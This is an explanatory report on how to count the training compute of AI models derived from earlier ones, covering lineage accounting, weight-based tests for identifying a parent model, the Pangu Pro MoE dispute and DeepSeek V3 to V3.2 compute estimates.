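# How to count the training compute of AI models built from earlier models

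## What training compute is and three ways to count what a model inherits

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions and very large values. Researchers use the total to compare models across years and companies. Regulators use it to pick out models that deserve closer attention, because it rises with the cost of training and, more loosely, with what a model can do.

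The sum is simple when a developer trains a model from scratch in one continuous effort. But many developers start from the weights of an earlier model, either their own or someone else's. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes a programming model that the company made by further training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Whether the figure for Composer 2 should include the compute Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5 depends on what the figure is for.

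### Weights, training and checkpoints

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes data through layers of simple units, with a numerical strength, or weight, on each connection between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts these weights whenever the model makes mistakes (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). All the adjustable numbers in a model are called parameters, and nearly all of them are weights. Text enters the model as tokens, fragments about the length of a short word. The model predicts the next token, and the algorithm compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction.

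Pretraining repeats this over a huge body of text, often trillions of tokens, and yields a base model. Post-training then adapts the base model for use. It may include fine-tuning on example answers, or reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the algorithm strengthens whatever earned a reward. Post-training used to take little compute by comparison. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute in the usual case, and at about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a later study for the European Commission's research centre, cites a post-training share of roughly 20% for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, so counting only pretraining now leaves out more than it once did.

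Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, as training goes on. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports 360 checkpoints for a model with 65 billion parameters, each larger than 100 gigabytes. The Pythia models, a family that researchers use to study training, have 154 checkpoints each, up to training step 143,000, according to *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026). (A step is one update of the weights.) Each checkpoint is a working model. Anyone who has the file can load it and continue training with different data, which is what "starting from existing weights" means in the simplest case. The earlier model is then the parent of the new one.

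A model can inherit only part of its predecessor's weights. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers copied only the compatible core of its predecessor's weights, then trained the result on about 12 trillion tokens.

### Estimating the compute of one training run

Before anyone can add up a family of training runs, each run needs a number. The standard estimate for a language model is

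C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The six comes from two passes through the network. In the forward pass, which produces the prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so the pass costs 2N operations. The backward pass works out how each parameter should change, and costs about twice as much, 4N. Together they make 6N per token.

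The formula ignores some operations, mainly part of the computation that relates each token to the others in a long text. This makes little difference at ordinary text lengths. For Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, Erben and colleagues got 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the formula and 4.06 × 10²⁵ with a detailed calculation, a gap of about 6%.

For mixture-of-experts models, N should be the number of active parameters, meaning those the model uses for one token. These models split some of their layers into many blocks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. Kimi K2.5, for example, has 1.04 trillion parameters in total, of which 32 billion are active. Training it on one trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 32 billion × 1 trillion, or 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Using the total parameter count would give 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than thirty times too much.

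Other departures from the plain recipe also change the count. If a developer freezes some of the parameters and trains the rest, each frozen parameter takes about four operations per token instead of six, because the algorithm skips the computation needed to change it. Reinforcement learning adds compute, because the model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them. In AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that learned by playing against itself, generating one move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and training on that move took about 10¹¹. Erben and colleagues count the generation as training compute, arguing that the moves were useful only to the model as it stood at that moment. A 6ND estimate over the training examples alone would have left out nearly all of the total.

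The alternative is to estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved. *Estimation*, a guide to the research group Epoch AI's database of models, applies this method to ImageGPT, an early image model from OpenAI. Training took 2,500 chip-days on a processor with a peak of 125 trillion operations per second, which gives 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP at an assumed 30% of peak. Across 23 models for which both methods were possible, Erben and colleagues found that the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, which is tolerable for a quantity that people mostly compare in powers of ten.

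A company that downloads another developer's model has no record of the machines that trained it, but may well know the model's parameter and token counts if the developer published them. 6ND is therefore often the only estimate of inherited compute that the company can make for itself.

### Added, lineage and effective compute

Added compute is the compute a developer uses to train a model after taking over the parent's weights. The closest published argument for counting this way is *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), which proposes that a project count all the compute it uses itself and leave out the compute used to create existing open resources. That total is broader than added compute because it includes experiments and failed attempts. The difference is large, as Epoch AI reports in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*.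 Added compute is therefore a fair measure of the work on one model, but it leaves out much of a developer's total compute budget.

Lineage compute is the total compute of every stretch of training whose weights passed into the model, counting each stretch once, regardless of who paid for it. Two models can share most of their lineage. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the company built the model on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as Composer 2, so both models inherit that checkpoint's compute and each adds its own.

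"Lineage" here refers to weights only. If a developer trains a new model on text generated by an older model, the older model may have shaped the new one a good deal, but the new model inherits none of its weights, so the older model's training compute is not counted as part of the lineage. Some accounting rules count part of this compute under other headings.

Effective compute is the compute that training from scratch would need to reach the same performance. It is the count to use when the question is how strong a model is likely to be. Unlike added and lineage compute, it can't come from a ledger of past runs, because someone has to test the model and compare it with a reference. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) gives a procedure for a related measure that shows how this works:

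1. Train a baseline model by an ordinary recipe and record its loss, the size of its prediction errors on text it has not seen, at regular steps.
2. Fit a curve to these records, so that any loss corresponds to some number of baseline steps.
3. Measure the loss of the model in question and read off the matching number of steps.
4. Divide by the step count for the fully trained baseline.

Suppose the baseline ran for 100,000 steps and the other model's loss matches the baseline's at step 60,000. The ratio is 0.6, so the model is worth 60% of the baseline's training. This conversion is useful because loss falls more slowly as compute grows, so the same small gap in loss can represent a little extra training early in a run but a lot late in it.

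Effective compute can differ greatly from the other two counts. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training and similar enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, for the small outlay mentioned above. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, this is because training techniques differ in how much capability they add per unit of compute, and reasoning training is the clearest example. A short period of the right training may therefore add little to lineage compute but still change what the model can do. A long period of earlier training also sometimes contributes little that the later model still uses.

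The drawback of effective compute is that it has no single value, because it depends on the baseline recipe and on the test. Heim and Koessler point out that researchers have not agreed on a performance metric or on when in a model's life to apply it. A model's effective compute may be five times its lineage compute when measured on mathematics problems, but no more than its lineage compute when measured on general text. The usual approach is therefore to establish lineage compute first and then ask how far it misstates the model's strength.

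### Counting each stretch of training once

Lineage compute is the total compute used in every stretch of training that led to the finished model. The training runs form a family tree, which can be traced backwards from the finished model through every set of weights that fed into it, until each line ends at a run that began from random numbers. Each stretch of training along the way counts once, even if several paths lead from it to the final model.

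An invented example shows why the last clause matters. A developer trains a base model for 10 units of compute. It then trains one copy on code for 2 more units and another on medical text for 2 more, and merges the two copies by averaging their weights, which takes almost no compute. The tree has three stretches of training: the base run, the code run and the medical run. Lineage compute is therefore 10 + 2 + 2 = 14 units.

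Lineage compute counts the base run once, even though both parents inherit it. Each parent's total of 12 is correct, but both totals include the same 10 from the base run, so adding them to get 24 counts that run twice. Subtracting the overlap gives 12 + 12 − 10 = 14. In mathematical terms, lineage compute is the size of a union of sets, not the sum of their sizes.

| Way of counting the merged model | Calculation | Result |
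|---|---|---|
| Lineage compute | 10 + 2 + 2 | 14 |
| Parents' totals added together | 12 + 12 | 24 |
| Largest parent only | 10 + 2 | 12 |
| Added compute, if one developer took the base model and did the rest | 2 + 2 | 4 |

The error grows with the number of related models merged. A merge of eight such specialists has a lineage compute of 10 + 8 × 2 = 26 units, but their totals sum to 96. The error also compounds from one generation to the next. If the developer later averages the merged model with its own medical parent, that step involves no new training, so lineage compute stays at 14. Adding totals gives 26 if the merged model was recorded correctly at 14, and 36 if it was recorded at 24.

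Unlike lineage compute, added compute depends on whose computation is counted. The figure of 4 assumes a developer that took an existing base model and trained both specialists from it. If a hobbyist instead downloads the two finished specialists and averages them on a laptop, the hobbyist's added compute is close to zero, while the lineage compute is still 14.

Published guidance mostly supports the count-once rule. For models that share a base and then diverge, Erben and colleagues recommend counting the base once and adding the compute each specialist received on its own, which gives the 14 units above. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, treats independently trained models that a developer combines and then trains further as one model "with all the resulting computation", but it gives no rule for counting a common ancestor. Neither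 source counts branches that the developer discarded. If the developer in the example had also trained a legal specialist for 2 units and discarded it, the merged model's lineage would still total 14 units.

Erben and colleagues suggest an exception for developers who build a new model out of existing ones, for instance by turning several of them into the experts of a mixture-of-experts model. In that case, they suggest counting the compute of the largest constituent instead of the sum. They doubt that a combination of ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each should count as 10²⁶ FLOP, since it may only draw on abilities its parts already had. They admit that this rule would let a developer hide compute by joining one large model to many slightly smaller ones.

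The argument is persuasive about capability, and it also applies to merged models, whose capability seldom grows in proportion to the compute used to train their parts. It is a weaker reason to change the record of what training took place. Training that shaped the weights happened whether or not it proved useful, and a count that leaves it out would not distinguish a merger of ten large models from a merger of one large model and nine trivial ones. Keeping lineage compute as a plain sum over distinct stretches of training, and using effective compute to assess capability, avoids confusing how much training happened with how much it helped.

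### Starting from an intermediate checkpoint

A new model can start from a checkpoint saved partway through its parent's training. It then inherits only the training up to that checkpoint, because the parent's later training did not affect the weights the new model received.

If someone takes the checkpoint from the 10-unit base run at the point where it had used 6 units, and trains it for 2 more, the new model's lineage compute is 8 units. Counting the base model's published total of 10 would overstate the inherited compute by the 4 units used after that checkpoint. Pythia's closely spaced checkpoints allow the same calculation on a real run. When model size and batch size (the amount of text per step) stay constant, compute rises in proportion to steps, so a model that starts from step 71,000 of 143,000 inherits just under half of the full run's compute.

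Applying the rule to a tree means splitting a run wherever a branch leaves it. For example, merging the 8-unit model with a specialist that added 2 units of its own to the finished base gives a total of 14 units: the first 6 units of the base run, its last 4, and 2 from each specialist run. The first 6 units count only once even though both models inherited them, and the last 4 count even though only the second specialist did.

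Real training runs branch in this way inside a single project. While making Composer 2, Cursor gave Kimi K2.5 a further stage of large-scale training, called continued pretraining. It took a checkpoint from the middle of this stage and trained some extra layers on top of it to help the model produce text faster. The main run continued, and Cursor added the extra layers to the model for the last two phases of the stage. A lineage count takes the main run in full and adds only the operations that trained the extra layers on the side branch, because the main run already includes the training before the checkpoint.

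The same reasoning applies when developers average several checkpoints from one run, as the developers of Solar Open 2 did with four checkpoints at the end of pretraining. If the checkpoints lie along a single line, each includes all the training of the one before it and some more. The lineage is therefore the run up to the latest checkpoint in the average, counted once.

### What turns on the choice

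For a model trained from scratch, a single count of training compute can serve several purposes. Heim and Koessler include among its advantages that it tracks the model's capabilities, and so its risks, as well as what the developer could afford, and so the developer's capacity to carry regulatory duties. For a model built from an earlier one, lineage compute is the better guide to capabilities, and added compute is the better guide to what the developer could afford. Composer 2, for example, scored at what Cursor called frontier levels on public programming tests in March 2026, but Moonshot had done part of the training behind those scores.

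The choice of counting method matters in practice because some laws attach duties to a compute figure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model has capabilities on a par with the most advanced ones if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. A United States executive order of 2023, since revoked, set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. The merged model from the example would exceed a threshold of 12 units if counted by lineage, at 14, but would fall far below it if counted by added compute, at 4. Only the mistaken sum of 24 would exceed a threshold of 20.

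A rule that counted only added compute would encourage two companies to split one large training run so that each stayed under the threshold. Adding up the parents' totals would make the rule apply to people who average a few published models on a laptop, even though no one had trained anything larger than before.

The counting rule also affects what trend lines can show. Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to five-fold a year between 2018 and 2024, a figure that analysts use to judge how fast the field is moving. Such a series needs one rule for models built from earlier ones. Epoch AI, for example, includes pretrained base models in a model's total and keeps fine-tuning compute in a separate column. Lineage totals suit a chart of how much training went into each new model, but adding them up overstates the compute an industry used. If a company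 trains a base model for 10 units and releases five separate updates of 1 unit each, the six lineage totals sum to 65 units, although the company used only 15.

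## Finding out which earlier model a model was built from

Leaving a parent model out of the lineage removes all of that parent's training compute from the total, an error that can be much larger than any imprecision in the 6ND estimate. Many developers name the parent, so the search begins with documents and files that anyone can read in minutes. Tests on the weights come last, because they take more work and need a list of candidate parents.

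### Documents and files

The technical report and the model card, the description that accompanies the weights, are the best places to start. The exact checkpoint is the detail to look for, and version numbers are a poor substitute. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, could not tell from Alibaba's technical report whether Qwen2.5-7B continues the training of Qwen2-7B.

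The next source is the base-model field on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing weights, where a developer can enter the parent's name. The field is optional, and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites a survey that found no documented parent for more than 60% of the site's models, so an empty field doesn't show that a developer trained the model from scratch. If the field names a parent, the researcher still has to look up that model's own parent, and so on.

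Licence files and copyright notices sometimes reveal a source that the developer's report omits, because many open licences require anyone who passes the material on to keep the notice. But a notice in a code file proves only that someone reused the code, since a developer can use another company's code to train a model from scratch.

The configuration file lists the model's dimensions, such as its number of layers, and the tokenizer file lists its vocabulary. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't change the dimensions, so a match narrows the candidates, but it doesn't prove that one model was built from the other. OpenLLaMA has the same dimensions as Meta's Llama, but its developers trained it independently. A mismatch doesn't rule out a parent either. Meta made the 16-layer Llama 3.2-1B by pruning the 32-layer Llama 3.1-8B, and a developer can also replace a model's tokenizer and retrain it.

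### Why inherited weights are recognisable

Training from scratch starts from random weights, and their effect lasts through training. The thousands of hidden units in each layer are interchangeable, in that swapping two of them along with all their connections doesn't change the model's output. The random starting weights determine which unit ends up with which function. In two independently trained models, the fifth unit of one therefore has no more in common with the fifth unit of the other than with any other unit, even if both developers used the same data. The two sets of weights are close to uncorrelated when compared position by position.

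Further training adjusts each unit starting from its existing weights, so the fifth unit of a fine-tuned model still resembles the fifth unit of its parent. Zhang and Goldstein give a more general version of the argument. Some changes to the weights, such as certain rotations, have no effect on the output. The loss is flat in those directions, so training does not move the weights along them, and their position in those directions stays where the random initialisation set it. This holds exactly only for idealised training algorithms, but Zhang and Goldstein still found strong traces of the initialisation in models trained on trillions of further tokens.

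The simplest statistic for comparing two models' weights is cosine similarity. It treats each model's weights as one long list of numbers and measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for no relation. In *modelDNA*, a fine-tune of Llama 2 7B scores 0.9998 against its parent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports 0.09 and 0.16 for two pairs of independently trained models.

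### A test with a known false-alarm rate

A raw similarity score still leaves someone to decide how high is too high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, avoid this by calculating how often unrelated models would produce a given result. Their test works on models of the same architecture:

1. Take the weights that lead into the hidden units of one layer, so that each unit has its own row of numbers.
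2. Compute the cosine similarity between every unit in the first model and every unit in the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of units with the highest total similarity.
4. Check whether the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation, r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the gap between a unit's position in one model and its partner's position in the other.
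5. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the models were independent, and combine the p-values from all layers.

If the models are related, most units pair with their counterparts and r is close to 1, whereas if they are independent, the pairing is random and r is close to 0. The p-value is exact as long as the first model's training treated all hidden units alike, as standard methods do. Relying on it doesn't require trusting the second model's developer. Someone who counts any p-value below 0.01 as a match will wrongly flag about 1% of unrelated pairs.

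Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 public models with the Llama 7B architecture, which make 210 pairs. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for ordinary software to store. One of the related models, Llemma, was built from Llama 2 by training on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself. Continued pretraining on that scale adds a lot of compute, but the test can still link the model to its parent.

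### Shuffled, pruned and enlarged models

Shuffling a model's hidden units is an easy way to hide which model it was built from, because it leaves the output unchanged but destroys the order that cosine similarity relies on. *Training Leaves Traces* reports that cosine similarity lost about 95% of its signal when the researchers shuffled units in fine-tunes of four well-known models.

Zhu and colleagues designed a second test that still works after someone shuffles a model's hidden units. In most current language models, each hidden unit receives its input through two separate sets of weights, and anyone who moves a unit has to move its weights in both sets. The test matches the units of one model to those of the other, once using the first set and once using the second, then checks whether the two pairings agree. Shuffling changes both pairings in the same way, so related models still show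 agreement. The result is no longer an exact p-value, but it behaved like one across the 141 pairs of unrelated models and was practically zero for all the related pairs. It stayed that low when the researchers retrained individual layers of a model from scratch.

The simple statistic also fails after pruning, which removes units or whole layers. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that cosine similarity falls almost to zero in pruned versions of Llama 2 7B. Zhang and Goldstein work around this by starting with the embeddings, the table that assigns each token a row of numbers. They look for the rotation that best maps one model's table onto the other's, which is close to a plain reordering of columns if the models are related and looks random if they aren't. The p-value is roughly n! × exp(−c²/2), where n is the number of columns and c measures how close the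 rotation is to the best reordering.

Zhang and Goldstein tried their test on a small Qwen model after discarding its embeddings and retraining with a different tokenizer. The test found no link to the original model after 1.6 billion tokens, but after 3.3 billion the p-value was about 10⁻⁴⁷⁵⁰. A recent tokenizer swap can therefore hide a parent from a test that uses only embeddings, though the other layers can still be compared. On LeaFBench, a public benchmark for such methods, their test classified every pair correctly.

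The tool in *modelDNA* is more convenient but somewhat less powerful. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model's weights and compares them with a library of 37 base models. In a trial on models whose developers had documented the parent, it identified the right parent in all 13 cases. It raised no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. However, it found no match for SOLAR-10.7B, whose developers had built it by stacking copies of layers from Mistral 7B. Zhang and Goldstein's method recovered exactly which layers they had used. A "no match" result from one tool is therefore weak evidence that a developer trained a model from scratch, especially if the model's dimensions are unusual.

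### From a match to a parent

A match shows that two models share an origin, but either could be the parent, or both could descend from a third. Zhu and colleagues' tests cannot tell these cases apart. The difference changes the count because a child inherits all of its parent's training, while siblings share only the training done before they split. Release dates usually help, and the weights themselves may too. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) describes a method that infers the direction of descent from the weights' kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme values are, which tends to drift one way during training.

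In rare cases, two models match even though they share no training compute, because both started from the same random numbers. This could happen when a developer reuses a random seed, so a match between two models from the same developer needs more support from documents than a match between models from different developers.

Bin Adil and Aamir's method can estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model, but only if the user supplies the right candidates. When they left out the true parent of one model, the calculation gave a grandparent a weight of 0.44. Lineage compute does not depend on the proportions, so the list of parents matters more than the fitted weights.

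### The dispute over Pangu Pro MoE

On 30 June 2025 Huawei released the weights of Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion parameters. Four days later an anonymous group called HonestAGI posted an analysis on GitHub alleging that Huawei had upcycled the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Upcycling means copying the layers of a smaller dense model into a mixture-of-experts design and then training it further. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) sets out the analysis in full.

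Yoon and colleagues compared how widely the values in each model's weight matrices spread, rather than comparing individual weights. They computed the standard deviation of each of the four weight matrices in every attention layer, which relates tokens to one another. This gave four curves per model, with one point per layer, which they rescaled and correlated between models. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B correlated at 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, an average of 0.927. Most pairs among the twelve models they examined fell between 0.3 and 0.7.

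Other evidence was circumstantial. zhangxinyue (2025) reported on the news site TMTPost that the group also pointed to a notice in Huawei's code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". ETO's *China's AI Action Plan* (2025), a digest of Chinese technology news, mentions a former employee who claimed that Huawei had reused elements of Qwen.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July, saying the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" (Reuters, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's Qwen*, 2025). According to Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM*, Huawei also said its developers had used other open-source code in line with the relevant standards. Reused code would explain the copyright notice even if Huawei copied no weights. The Decoder reported that HonestAGI's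 analysis later disappeared from GitHub, though an archived copy survived.

The statistic is useful in a case like this because shuffling units does not change a standard deviation, and upcycling often leaves the attention layers intact. Yoon and colleagues found similar curves in Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B and the smaller model that Alibaba openly upcycled to make it. Zhang and Goldstein later ran the same method on LeaFBench, where it identified 99.2% of related pairs at a false-positive rate of 1%.

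But the method reduces millions of weights to a single number, and very different matrices can have the same spread. Each curve has only as many points as the model has layers, and similar training recipes might produce similar curves. Alibaba's own models correlated with one another at 0.4 to 0.9, so 0.927 is just above the range for one company's models. Yoon and colleagues gave no false-positive rate, and the LeaFBench figure can't substitute for one because that benchmark has no models scaled up from smaller ones, which is the relation they alleged.

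The correlation is good reason to suspect a shared origin, but it does not establish one. A test that matches individual units or embeddings would be far stronger evidence, and it is possible because Huawei released the weights. Zhang and Goldstein included Pangu in their comparison but still list its origin as "unclear". For a compute count, it is sensible to keep two totals. Both include Huawei's own training, which Yoon and colleagues put at 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another, and the higher total also includes the training of Qwen2.5-14B.

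### When the developer does not disclose the base

None of these weight tests work on a closed model, which customers can use only through the developer's service. If a company releases a new version without disclosing whether it trained a new base, outsiders have little evidence beyond the model's output, which is a poor guide to ancestry. Zhu and colleagues found that CodeLlama's output differs more from that of its parent, Llama 2, than the outputs of two unrelated models differ from each other. Output can also make models look related when they aren't. *TokenPrint* (2026) reports that distillation, or training on another model's output, moved a Llama-based model measurably closer to DeepSeek-V3, with which it shared no weights. A new tokenizer or price hints at a new base, but a company can change either while keeping the old base.

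When an analyst can't tell whether a new release was built from an earlier model, the estimate should be a range that covers each scenario. Suppose a company's previous model had a lineage compute of 10 units. If the new release continues from that model, the analyst estimates 1 to 3 units of further training, for a total of 11 to 13. If the company trained a new base model instead, the analyst estimates 20 to 40 units from its known hardware. The full range is 11 to 40, but the analyst should report the two parts separately because neither scenario gives a figure between 13 and 20.

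Keeping the two scenarios separate also shows when the uncertainty matters. The release exceeds a threshold of 10 units in both scenarios, but it exceeds a threshold of 15 only if the base is new. An analyst who thinks continuation is 70% likely can report a 70% chance that the total is below 15. Averaging the midpoints with the same odds gives 17.4 units, which fits neither scenario.

Epoch AI's database names a base model for 709 of its 3,731 entries. A blank field could mean that the developer trained the model from scratch or that nobody knows whether it had a base model. The database also has a confidence rating and free-text notes, where an analyst can state which applies and give the compute total for each case.

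## Counting continued pretraining and updated versions of one base model

Lineage compute is easiest to count when a developer trains one finished base model further and releases the result. It is the parent's total compute plus the compute used in the new training. The main difficulty is measuring the new training, because developers seldom continue a run the way they began it, and the 6ND formula can leave out most of the compute if the new texts are long.

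### How developers continue pretraining

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers raise it quickly at the start of pretraining and lower it towards the end so that the weights settle. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the schedule for DeepSeek-V3, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The rate rose to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ over the first 2,000 steps and stayed there until the model had processed 10 trillion tokens. It then fell in stages and was 7.3 × 10⁻⁶, about a thirtieth of its peak, when training ended at 14.8 trillion tokens.

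A model learns new material slowly at such a low rate. The usual remedy is re-warming, in which the developer raises the rate again before training on the new data. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) tested re-warming on a model that had learned from one public text collection, the Pile, and was then trained on another, SlimPajama.

Bigger steps also overwrite some of what the model has already learned. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) reports that raising the learning rate and lowering it again increases both learning and forgetting. Developers limit forgetting by mixing some of the old data into the new, which is called replay. Replayed tokens take as much compute to process as new ones, so D in the formula has to include them. If replay makes up 5% of the mixture, a run on 200 billion new tokens processes about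 210 billion in total.

The same paper proposes "infinite" schedules, which hold the learning rate steady for as long as the developer wants and lower it only to produce a finished model. A later run can then resume from a checkpoint saved before the rate fell, without re-warming. The new model inherits only the compute spent up to that checkpoint. For example, a model resumed from DeepSeek-V3's 10-trillion-token checkpoint would inherit about 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not the 3.3 × 10²⁴ of the whole run.

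Developers also use continued pretraining to extend the context length, the amount of text a model can handle at once. They train mostly on short sequences, which take less compute per token, and switch to long ones near the end. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on sequences of about 4,000 tokens (4K) and then ran two extension phases of 1,000 steps each. The first phase used 1,920 sequences of 32K tokens per step, and the second used 480 sequences of 128K. Multiplying steps, sequences and length gives 63 billion tokens per phase, or 126 billion in all. DeepSeek kept the learning rate at the low final value from pretraining in both phases, presumably because the model had to adapt to longer text and not to a new subject.

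### DeepSeek-V3 and V3.1

V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. For its main pretraining run, the formula gives 6 × 37 billion active parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025. On the model card, DeepSeek says it built the new base model on "the original V3 base checkpoint" by running the two context extension phases on far more tokens, 630 billion at 32K and 209 billion at 128K. The model still has 37 billion active parameters, so the added compute is 6 × 37 billion × 839 billion, or 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP. This is 5.7% of V3's pretraining compute and brings lineage compute to about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

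When the parameter count stays the same, it cancels out, and the ratio of added to inherited compute equals the ratio of added to inherited tokens. An analyst can therefore calculate the ratio for a closed model without knowing its size. But catalogues often repeat the parent's token count for the updated model. OpenRouter, a site that sells access to many developers' models, lists 14.8 trillion training tokens in *DeepSeek V3.1 Base*. That is V3's figure and leaves out the 839 billion tokens that V3.1 added.

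The phrase "original V3 base checkpoint" could mean V3 before its own context extension, in which case V3.1's longer phases replaced the original ones, or the finished base model, in which case V3.1 inherited another 126 billion tokens of training. By the formula, the difference is 2.8 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1% of the total.

### When long sequences make the formula too low

The main computation 6ND leaves out is the part of attention that compares each token with the ones before it. These comparisons use no parameters, but their number grows with sequence length, so a token in a long document takes more compute to process than a token in a short one.

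Epoch AI's guide to estimating compute gives the cost of this step for one layer. For training, it leads to the following estimate per token:

C per token ≈ 6N + 3 × layers × heads × (k + v) × L

Here L is the sequence length. Heads are the parallel units that make the comparisons in each layer, and k and v are the sizes of each head's keys and values, the two sets of numbers it works with. The guide's formula assumes that every token is compared with the whole sequence. The version above halves the number of comparisons because a language model compares a token only with earlier ones, which on average make up half the sequence.

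V3 has 61 layers and 128 heads per layer, with k = 192 and v = 128. The extra term is therefore about 7.5 million operations for each token of sequence length.

| Sequence length | Parameter operations per token | Attention operations per token | True cost relative to 6N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4K | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 0.3 × 10¹¹ | 1.1 |
| 32K | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 |
| 128K | 2.2 × 10¹¹ | 9.8 × 10¹¹ | 5.4 |

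At the 4K length of V3's main run, the formula misses about 12% of the total compute, which hardly matters. It misses half at around 30,000 tokens and more than four-fifths at 128K.

All of V3.1's added training took place at the two longer lengths. With attention included, the 630 billion tokens at 32K took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP and the 209 billion at 128K about 2.5 × 10²³, for a total of 5.5 × 10²³, almost three times the simple estimate. Including attention raises V3's main run only to 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the added share is about 15% rather than 5.7%. Without the halving, it would be about 22%.

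DeepSeek's records of chip time support a correction of this kind. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives a figure of 180,000 GPU hours per trillion tokens for pretraining, where a GPU hour is one processor running for an hour. V3's own context extension took 119,000 GPU hours for only 126 billion tokens, or about 950,000 per trillion. Each token therefore took more than five times as much chip time as in pretraining, while the estimate above predicts 3.3 times as many operations. The rest of the gap may be because processors work less efficiently on long sequences.

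The same records give a rough range for V3.1. The 119,000 hours cover both phases, but a token at 32K should take at least as long as one at 4K, and a token at 128K at least as long as one at 32K. If V3.1's training ran at the same speeds, its two phases took between 470,000 and 790,000 GPU hours, or 18% to 30% of the time DeepSeek spent on V3's main run. GPU hours are not the same as FLOP, but this range fits a share of 15% much better than one below 6%.

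For a model with a context extension, an analyst should find out how many tokens the developer trained on at each length. If the developer gives only a total, the analyst can calculate a range by assuming first that all the tokens were at the shortest length, then that all were at the longest. For V3.1's 839 billion tokens, that range would run from 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP at 32K to 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 128K.

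### V3.2 and the cost of changing a model's design

DeepSeek continued the line in late 2025 with V3.2, which differs from its predecessor mainly in how attention works. A small added component, the indexer, scores all the earlier tokens, and the model then applies full attention to only the 2,048 that score highest. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), training started from the base checkpoint of V3.1-Terminus, a revised version of V3.1, and had two stages:

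1. DeepSeek froze the rest of the model and trained only the indexer, for 1,000 steps of 16 sequences each, or 2.1 billion tokens.
2. It then trained the whole model with the new attention for 15,000 steps of 480 sequences each, or 943.7 billion tokens.

All the sequences were 128K tokens long. The indexer stage was mostly forward passes and took roughly 10²¹ FLOP even with attention included, which is too little to affect the total. The formula gives 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP for the other stage. It underestimates compute by less here than in V3.1's 128K phase, because each token attends to 2,048 others instead of about 65,000 on average. But the indexer still scans the whole sequence, so the formula remains a lower bound.

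If V3.1-Terminus has the same base as V3.1, the formula puts the lineage compute of V3.2's base model at about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V3.2's new stages added more compute than V3.1's did by the same simple count, but DeepSeek found that V3.2 performed similarly to V3.1-Terminus. DeepSeek wanted the model to process long texts more efficiently, and it used the same mix of training data as in the earlier extension. An update can therefore add a lot of compute without making a model much more capable.

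Post-training became a much larger part of the total between V3 and V3.2. V3's post-training used only 5,000 GPU hours, about 0.2% of the time spent on pretraining, whereas *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports a post-training budget above 10% of the pretraining cost. If that pretraining cost is for V3's original run and is proportional to compute, the post-training budget was more than 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP, which exceeds the formula's figure for the new pretraining stages.

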